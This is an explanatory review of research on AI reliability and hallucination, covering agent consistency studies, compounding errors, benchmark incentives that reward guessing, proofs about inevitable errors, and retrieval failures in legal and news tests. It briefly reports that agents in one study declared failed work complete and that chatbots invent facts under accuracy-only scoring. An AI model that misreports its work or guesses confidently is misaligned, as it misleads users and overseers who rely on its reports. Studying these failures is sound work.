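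The finding that errors scatter more as reasoning grows longer holds up better. Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, so a flaw that raises the scatter score with accuracy should have lowered the score for longer reasoning, but the score rose. Long reasoning may still not be the cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of a question's options than a short one can, in which case the extra scatter would come from the question, not the model.

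Althoubi's result and the finding about length can both be true because the two studies compared different things. In Althoubi's study, switching reasoning on made wrong answers more alike. In the other study, reasoning was already on, and answers that were longer than usual for a question were less alike.

The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from 2025, and newer models' answers to clear questions vary little. Graham and colleagues put 175 short questions to 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, 20 times each. All 20 answers took compatible positions on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The test provides little evidence about long tasks.

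### Have agents become more reliable?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means repeating a task gives the same result. Robustness means the agent keeps working when instructions are reworded, tools break or data formats change. Predictability means its stated confidence matches its success. Safety concerns how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

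They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. One test, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web research and handling files. In the other, τ-bench, the agent deals with airline customers, and the researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats.

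One score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency and the agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures didn't improve much. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when someone reworded the instructions.

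Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. The scoring may also explain part of the result, because a weak model that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect score for consistency.

The study covers only two tests, and a different program for running the agents might have changed the results. The published version corrects a mistake in the consistency calculation from an earlier preprint, so readers should be careful with the preprint's figures.

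Later results are more encouraging for some models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of attempts, and its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, averaged over the tasks, was 12%. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 58% and 47%. Reliability therefore rose much more than accuracy between these two models. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of 20 successes in a row, at 48%. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was only 18%.

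GPT-6 Astra's two figures also suggest that its remaining failures mostly recur on the same tasks. If it had a 58% chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. It must therefore succeed nearly every time on almost half of the tasks, which leaves an average success rate of about 20% on the rest. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives about 40% on the tasks it couldn't complete reliably. Retrying after a failure would therefore work more often for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-6 Astra.

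### Small errors over many steps

Agents often work through tasks with many steps, and small error rates compound. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a study of how reliably models perform elementary skills, notes that basic slips can make later parts of a task fail and that completion rates drop sharply as tasks get longer.

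A common measure of an agent's ability is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites an update from this year in which the best model measured reached about five working hours. The figure was doubling about every four months, so newer models have probably passed it. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task has an 87% chance on a one-hour task and reaches 99% only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

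These calculations assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one task out of 100 and gets every step of that task wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Its average error rate per step is still 1%, but it completes 99% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. One error can also cause another, as when an agent books a flight to the wrong city and then books a hotel there.

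These calculations also assume that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it corrects nine mistakes out of ten, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Hägele and colleagues make the related point that variance usually accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it.

Agents don't always notice their mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study of ten models in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents, in which three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Those models are older than today's best. Some mistakes can't be undone by the time anyone notices them. An agent can draft a refund 11 times and compare the drafts before paying, but more drafts can't reverse a payment to the wrong customer.

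## Must a model trained to predict text make things up?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai when it could have said it didn't know. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes such made-up answers to two stages of development. Pretraining pushes a model to make up facts it hasn't learned, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could remove this habit, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

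The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and develops an argument that Kalai and colleagues first published in September 2025. If the argument is right, a model that has only been pretrained must make some things up, but a finished chatbot can avoid this by declining to answer some questions.

### Judging statements and generating them

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free training text. But neither has learned to predict text well, so a proof that prediction leads to errors has to exclude them. Kalai and colleagues do this by comparing the task of generating a statement with the task of judging whether one is valid.

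Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about people's birthdays. Each is either valid or an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid. In the judging task, half of the statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then

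generated errors ≥ 2 × misjudged statements − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the probability that the model's output is an error. "Misjudged statements" is the share of the judging task that the model gets wrong. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is tiny when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

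The proof covers two kinds of misjudgement. The model can accept an error, which means it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, which is one source of the factor of 2. The model can also reject a valid statement by giving it too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the statements it rejects have the same total probability in its output as in the training text. Very little of that probability can fall on valid statements, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest falls on errors.

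The example of a single unknown birthday shows how close the bound can be to the true error rate. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. The right date makes up half of the judging task, so the model misjudges 50% of the task. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

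If a model has learned the date, it makes no misjudgments, so the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. The bound also falls below zero for a model that always answers "I don't know", but here the cause is δ. If the training text always gives the date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs there, so δ equals 1.

Pretraining keeps δ small because it minimises a loss that is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. If the model gave its accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling all their probabilities by one factor would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have minimised it. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

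The proof applies to any model fitted to the statistics of a body of text, whether or not it produces text one word at a time. Setting the temperature to zero would not help with the unknown birthday, because the single date the model gave would still have a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Sampling is therefore a poor explanation for invented facts of this kind.

### Facts that appear only once

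For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues turn the bound into a number that a developer could estimate from the training data. They count the questions whose answer appears exactly once and divide by the number of training examples to get what they call the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

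The number of singletons indicates how many facts the model never saw, using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The model may still get the singletons themselves right. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing, and a calibrated model spreads its probability for each missing birthday over dates that are nearly all wrong.

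With all its terms, the bound is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The next term allows for luck in which facts reached the training data. With 100 million examples it is about 1.5 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18% if δ is zero. With one million examples it is about 12 points, and the guarantee shrinks to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method makes errors at no more than roughly the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

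The theorem assumes that the training data consist of questions and answers, with the questions in the same proportions as users will ask them. The researchers call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. That seems right for users who ask about obscure people, but users who ask mainly about celebrities should see fewer errors. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because both appear many times in the training text.

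The singleton rate explains invented references to books and articles less well. People cite the same publication in many places, so the singleton rate for references should be low, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. The singleton rate therefore sets a minimum for the error rate, which can be much higher.

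Miao and Kearns (2026) tested the theory in simulations. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) reports that they varied the novelty of the training set and that hallucination changed as the theory predicts. Part of Miao and Kearns's work used n-gram models, an old and simple type that predicts each word from the few words before it. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, repeated that set-up and found that every new statement the models produced was a hallucination. They then trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The more new text a model produced, the more of its output was rejected. These results support the theory for pretrained models, but they are weak evidence about assistants because an n-gram model can't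 reason or decline to answer.

Ramesh, Pillutla and colleagues (2026) ran a less direct test on a larger model in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Differentially private training adds noise to limit any single example's influence on the model, which ought to make rare facts harder to learn. They trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training text, then had it write articles from the titles alone. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct on average after ordinary training and 31.6% after the stricter form of private training. On science topics, the figures were 56.1% and 53.5%.

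The privately trained models wrote false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn. In tests that controlled how often a fact appeared, it had to be repeated several times before these models learned it at all. This agrees with the singleton theory, but the noise also made the models' next-word predictions less certain in general, which alone could cause errors.

### Errors that more data wouldn't fix

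Kalai and colleagues use the same theorem to show that a model also makes errors if it can't represent the task, even when it isn't missing any facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

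Letter counting is a more recent case. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK, and other chatbots gave answers as high as seven. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't receive most of the letters separately. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and correctly counts one D. If the two models had similar training text, as the researchers assume, V3's errors came from the model rather than its data.

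Other tasks are too hard for any computer. If someone asks for the content of a well-encrypted message without giving the key, the only good answer is "I don't know". The training text also contains falsehoods, which a pretrained model may repeat, though post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Finally, a question may differ from anything in the training text. The researchers give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

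### Why post-training leaves the habit in place

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three had been through post-training, and calibration no longer required them to answer.

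The researchers attribute this to how most tests are scored, with one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has none, so over thousands of questions the model that guesses scores higher. Developers use these scores to choose their data, designs and training methods, so they may end up selecting for guessing even if nobody wants it.

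*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. On that scale, "I don't know" may get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply that contains some invented facts gets a 5 or 6.

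This review shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how much hallucination it causes. Measuring that would require training the same model twice under different scoring. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but the argument is still plausible because evaluation scores guide development.

### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

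q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. (The September 2025 version of the paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a misprint. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% sure would gain by answering, although the examiner asked for 75%.)

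Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the benchmarks that developers already care about, since special tests of hallucination have attracted little attention. They want each benchmark to state its penalty because no single level suits every use. For example, a made-up weight limit for a lift does more damage than a made-up acronym.

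Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows how accuracy can hide errors. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president. The researchers ran the test once without mentioning the scoring and once with an instruction to make a best guess when unsure. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
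|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

In the first comparison, o4-mini has higher accuracy but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. An earlier comparison, which Kalai and colleagues took from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, shows the same pattern. There, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest.

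The two GPT-5-mini rows are the stronger evidence because they differ only in the instruction. Telling the model to guess raised its error rate from 21% to 77% and its accuracy by only 6 percentage points, with no change in what it knew. For this model, on these questions, readiness to answer is a root cause of most of the errors. The experiment doesn't show whether training rewards made o4-mini so ready to answer, since the two models differ in many other ways.

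Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model doesn't have to be large to detect its limits. A small model that can't answer questions in Māori can decline them all, while one that can answer some has to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct.

### How often frontier models guess

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four frontier models without mentioning the scoring. They also tried a simple check: each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and said "I don't know" if the answers disagreed. This table shows the error and abstention rates as rounded percentages, calculated from the published scores.

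| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly and almost never declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions but had about the same error rate, because it answered far fewer correctly. The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a model identifies questions it can't answer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since February, so the table is not a guide to the models people use now.

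The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The remaining errors include the self-consistent ones.

When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. (For a penalty of zero, they changed the check to pick the better of the two answers.) Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they were badly overconfident.

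The researchers acknowledge that the remedy also has a practical weakness, because real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. A model could learn to abstain when a question spells out a penalty for wrong answers, yet still guess confidently when a traveller asks about a visa without mentioning one.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, it still fails to give the correct answer to at least one question.

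The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. It assigns the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on to the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and numbers the questions in the same way. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all earlier models in the list, every model gets infinitely many wrong.

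This is valid mathematics, but it defines the truth to contradict the models. It gives no reason to expect errors about birthdays or visa rules, and Xu and colleagues say the theory doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computing ability. Their more practical point is that some tasks take too long. For example, listing every 50-character string made up of the letters a and b would take about 10¹⁵ lines, which no current model can produce.

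Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask the first question half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. All the questions after the twentieth then make up about one in a million requests, so a model could get every one of them wrong and users would rarely see those errors.

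Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, some training method can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. The method memorises every answer in the data, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are already about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. They offer the method only to prove the result. The proof answers the diagonal argument well, but it doesn't help with facts that real training data omit.

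Kalai and colleagues have a simpler reply. A system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It can still give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8. By Xu and colleagues' definition, this system fails because "I don't know" isn't the one correct answer, though they grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether declining to answer counts as an error, which it doesn't if a hallucination is a plausible but false statement.

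*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats a model's answer as the outcome of an auction among its internal parts. It concludes that when the parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can meet four requirements at once: reporting their knowledge truthfully, adding no unearned confidence, involving every relevant part and giving the best available answer. For example, a model that has no information on the outcome of trade talks can say so and seem unhelpful, or it can invent a tariff cut to make its answer seem complete.

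The table sets out how far each result reaches.

| Result | What it assumes | Does it cover a chatbot that can search and decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues: pretrained models err on facts they can't learn | Error-free training text and a calibrated model | No. Post-training can break calibration, and declining avoids the error |
| Xu and colleagues: every model fails on some questions | One computable correct answer per question, and learning only from examples of questions and answers | No, if it can search. The researchers exempt models that receive outside knowledge |
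| Suzuki and colleagues: errors can become negligible | Correct training data, in vast amounts, with the same mix of questions as in use | Only in principle, since nobody has that much data |
| Karpowicz: four good properties can conflict | Internal parts that contest shared knowledge, and a particular way of accounting for confidence | Perhaps for some questions, but the excess confidence it proves can accompany a true answer |

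### Limited memory

Declining to answer works only if a model can separate what it has learned from what it hasn't. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that limited memory makes this hard even under ideal conditions. They assume perfect data, the best possible training and a closed world, in which every claim outside a fixed list of facts counts as false. With no facts missing from its training data, the model only has to store the list and estimate how likely a given claim is to be on it.

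One might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts or to become less sure of all of them. Guo and Li prove that neither makes the best use of the memory, if the facts follow no pattern and are rare among plausible claims. The best strategy under the usual training loss is to give every fact the same high confidence, and to give exactly that confidence to a fraction q of the false claims as well. The memory this takes, in bits per fact, is

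log₂(1/q)

A model with 3 bits of memory per fact can't distinguish one in eight false claims from facts. With 10 bits, the fraction is about one in a thousand. Each extra bit halves it, but no finite amount of memory brings it to zero. A stricter confidence threshold doesn't help, because a threshold that rejects these false claims also rejects the facts.

To test this, they trained very small models to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave some strings that weren't on the list the same high confidence as strings that were. The formula gives the minimum memory needed for a given error rate, and the trained models used only about 12% more. The researchers also adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a larger model already trained on text, to recognise 10,000 book numbers (ISBNs) or made-up identity numbers. It used 14% to 22% more memory than the minimum. Its pretraining helped it learn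 faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and errors.

This qualifies the claim that a model able to abstain need not hallucinate. The claim holds for a database, but a neural network that stores arbitrary facts in limited memory can only make errors rare, unless it rejects every statement of that kind. Nobody knows how many bits a commercial model uses to store each birthday. Guo and Li expect its capacity for such facts to be much smaller than its size suggests, because language and reasoning skills take up the same space and matter more to the training loss. Their theory also explains why access to documents helps, since the model no longer has to store the facts itself.

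### The price of saying something new

Das and Srivastava prove that giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid errors if the model still produces statements that weren't in its training data. They call the probability of such statements the innovation rate. If true statements are rare among the unseen ones and the model can't tell which they are, its hallucination rate is, with high probability, close to its innovation rate. More training data doesn't change this as long as the model keeps innovating.

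The second assumption is strong. It is reasonable for facts like birthdays, but a model can work out that 2.35 is less than 8.75 without having read it. The framework also has no measure of truth beyond the source of the data. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it states something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true.

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They point out that AI models contributed this year to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a solution of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations that breaks down in finite time. Neither result could have come from a model that only repeated its training text. In their theory, scientific training data make some unseen claims more promising than others, though still uncertain. If each promising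 claim has a 10% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will produce about nine falsehoods for every discovery.

They also trained two families of open-weight models on materials science and gene regulation, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. They counted a discovery when a model produced a chemical formula or DNA change that matched a result from after its knowledge cutoff. A larger share of these facts led to more discoveries in both families. So the property of the training data that raises a pretrained model's minimum error rate also helps it make discoveries. A laboratory can test and discard nine wrong formulas, but the airline's customer may not learn until check-in that a visa rule was invented.

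## How much do errors come from missing contact with facts and sources?

If the software puts the official visa page into the prompt, the model no longer has to store the rule. The page provides source grounding, which is a connection to documents or data in the input. World grounding is a connection to the things the words are about. No document can give the airline's assistant this kind of grounding, such as direct experience of crossing a border.

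Philosophers have argued about world grounding for decades, but most of the measurements concern source grounding.

### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His best-known illustration is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry defines unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the learner never finds out that one of them refers to horses. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains, Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from the world outside the system, because they can't all get it from each other.

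Harnad also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes. A system with senses first learns to tell its inputs apart and sort them into categories. These categories ground a small set of elementary symbols, which the system combines to form the rest. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, "zebra" can be explained as a striped horse.

His target was the AI of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Language models are neural networks that turn tokens into long lists of numbers, so the problem doesn't automatically apply to them. Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that language models have a very similar problem. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker wants to communicate. A model trained only to predict text is given the language but not what the speaker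 wanted to communicate, so they conclude that it can't learn the relation between them.

In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the line and answers in place of one islander. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and it can't work out what to suggest from the patterns in earlier messages.

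Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a model can have some grounding without senses. On the theory they favour, an internal state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing and the system was shaped to use that information. Text carries information about the world because people write about the world. Post-training then rewards answers partly for being true, which is a standard outside the text. They think pretraining alone may be enough for grounding in limited domains.

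Harnad's problem predicts little about errors, because a system can produce correct output without understanding its symbols. A calculator, for example, adds correctly without understanding numbers. Bender and Koller's argument gives a clearer prediction, that a model trained on text should do well in situations that resemble the text and badly in new ones that depend on how objects behave. If Mollo and Millière are right, the errors should be more uneven, with fewer of them wherever training rewarded accuracy about the world.

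Bender and Koller tried the bear question and some simple sums on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it did badly on both. Current models handle both easily, but they have also had post-training, which GPT-2 lacked, so their success doesn't refute an argument about text prediction alone.

Newer trick questions are a better test. For example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions of this general type for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each has two possible actions, one of which sounds natural but can't work or breaks a condition in the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose the wrong action in 3.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 36.4%.

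We would expect these mistakes from a system that has learned to associate "50 metres" with "walk" but hasn't learned what a car wash is for. But the worst model failed ten times as often as the best, even though none of them has a body. Lacking a body may therefore explain why this type of error exists, but it can't explain why the rate varies so much. The variation fits Mollo and Millière's view better.

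### Do images, tools and action help?

Many chatbots now accept images, use software tools and act on other systems. Mollo and Millière regard images and a body as neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, and chatbots' errors support at least the claim that they are not sufficient. When users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, about footage of a burning building, it said the fire was in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* traced the scene to a street near Glasgow Central Station. The footage alone was not enough for the fact checkers, who worked out the location and compared details with other reports and images from the scene.

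Tools make a bigger difference because they can supply facts that neither the training text nor the user provided. A coding agent that runs its program and gets an error message learns something about the result of its own action, and an assistant with a search tool can fetch today's visa rule. In both cases, the model receives the new information as text in the prompt. Most of a deployed assistant's contact with the present world is therefore source grounding and can fail in the same ways as any other source grounding.

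### How retrieval works

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and compares it with the passages. A common measure of similarity between a question q and a passage d is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

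similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the weakness. Suppose the customer's question is (3, 4), the current visa page is (4, 3), and a page from 2023 that uses the customer's own phrasing is also (3, 4). The current page scores 24/25, or 0.96, while the outdated page scores 1 and ranks first. The measure compares what texts are about, which can be the same for an old rule and the new one that replaced it.

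Many systems combine this with a keyword search and use another model to choose among the results. The software then pastes the chosen passages into the prompt, and the language model writes the answer.

| Step | What should happen | How the airline's customer could still get the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The software finds passages that may contain the answer | The collection lacks the current page, or the search query leaves out the customer's nationality |
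| Selection | It keeps the passages that apply to this customer | It ranks an old page, or a rule for another passport, above the right one |
| Insertion | It copies the passages into the prompt with their dates and context | It cuts the page off, or separates a rule from its exception |
| Generation | The model answers from the passages | The model follows what it learned in training, misreads the passage or cites a page that doesn't support the answer |

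If each step works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all four work only 81% of the time. To find the failing step, the airline can paste the right passage into the prompt by hand. If the error persists, the problem is in generation. Otherwise it is in an earlier step, and the logs should show whether the search found the passage.

### What happened when people tested it

Legal research seems well suited to retrieval because court decisions are public, well indexed and easy to cite. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. If GPT-4 is a fair stand-in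 for the models inside the tools, retrieval removed roughly a quarter to three fifths of the errors.

One tool relied on a Supreme Court abortion ruling that the court had since overruled. The ruling was real and on the right subject but, like the 2023 visa page, out of date. The tests date from 2024, so the percentages no longer describe current tools, but a search can still return an overruled case even with a newer model.

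In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest test of how AI assistants answer questions about news. Participants asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" According to Popular Information, they used the free default versions, and journalists from 22 organisations reviewed the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. Al Jazeera reports that the test covered more than 2,700 answers. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

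The share of answers with sourcing failures differed widely between products, so the overall figure of 31% describes none of them very well. Tech Brew (2025) reports rates of 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. If each assistant answered about the same number of questions, Gemini produced 57% of all the failures, and the other three had an average failure rate of 18%. All four companies had the same web to search, so a gap this large suggests differences in how each product selects and cites its sources.

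Outdated facts were a common fault. ChatGPT named Francis as the sitting pope after his death. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that Copilot also called him the current pope, even though the same answer gave the date of his death.

The EBU and BBC study tested finished products. It didn't rerun the questions with the right article supplied, so its results don't show how many errors came from bad search results and how many from models misusing good ones.

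Tests from 2026 give very different error rates, largely because they use different questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims that were circulating in January, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. It also reports that 90% of those answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but this much broader category is a poor measure of factual error.

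NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more favourable results. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR said the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The products may have been better or the questions easier. Search may also easily find corrections for stories that NewsGuard has already checked.

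Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, got worse results in the same summer. Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors over five months when it asked chatbots about fake images and false claims, though this count can't be compared with the percentages above. The timing of the errors is more informative, because some came before Full Fact had written about the claim, when there may have been little to find. Others came afterwards, when a correct source was online and the chatbot either didn't find it or didn't use it. Some chatbots later corrected their errors.

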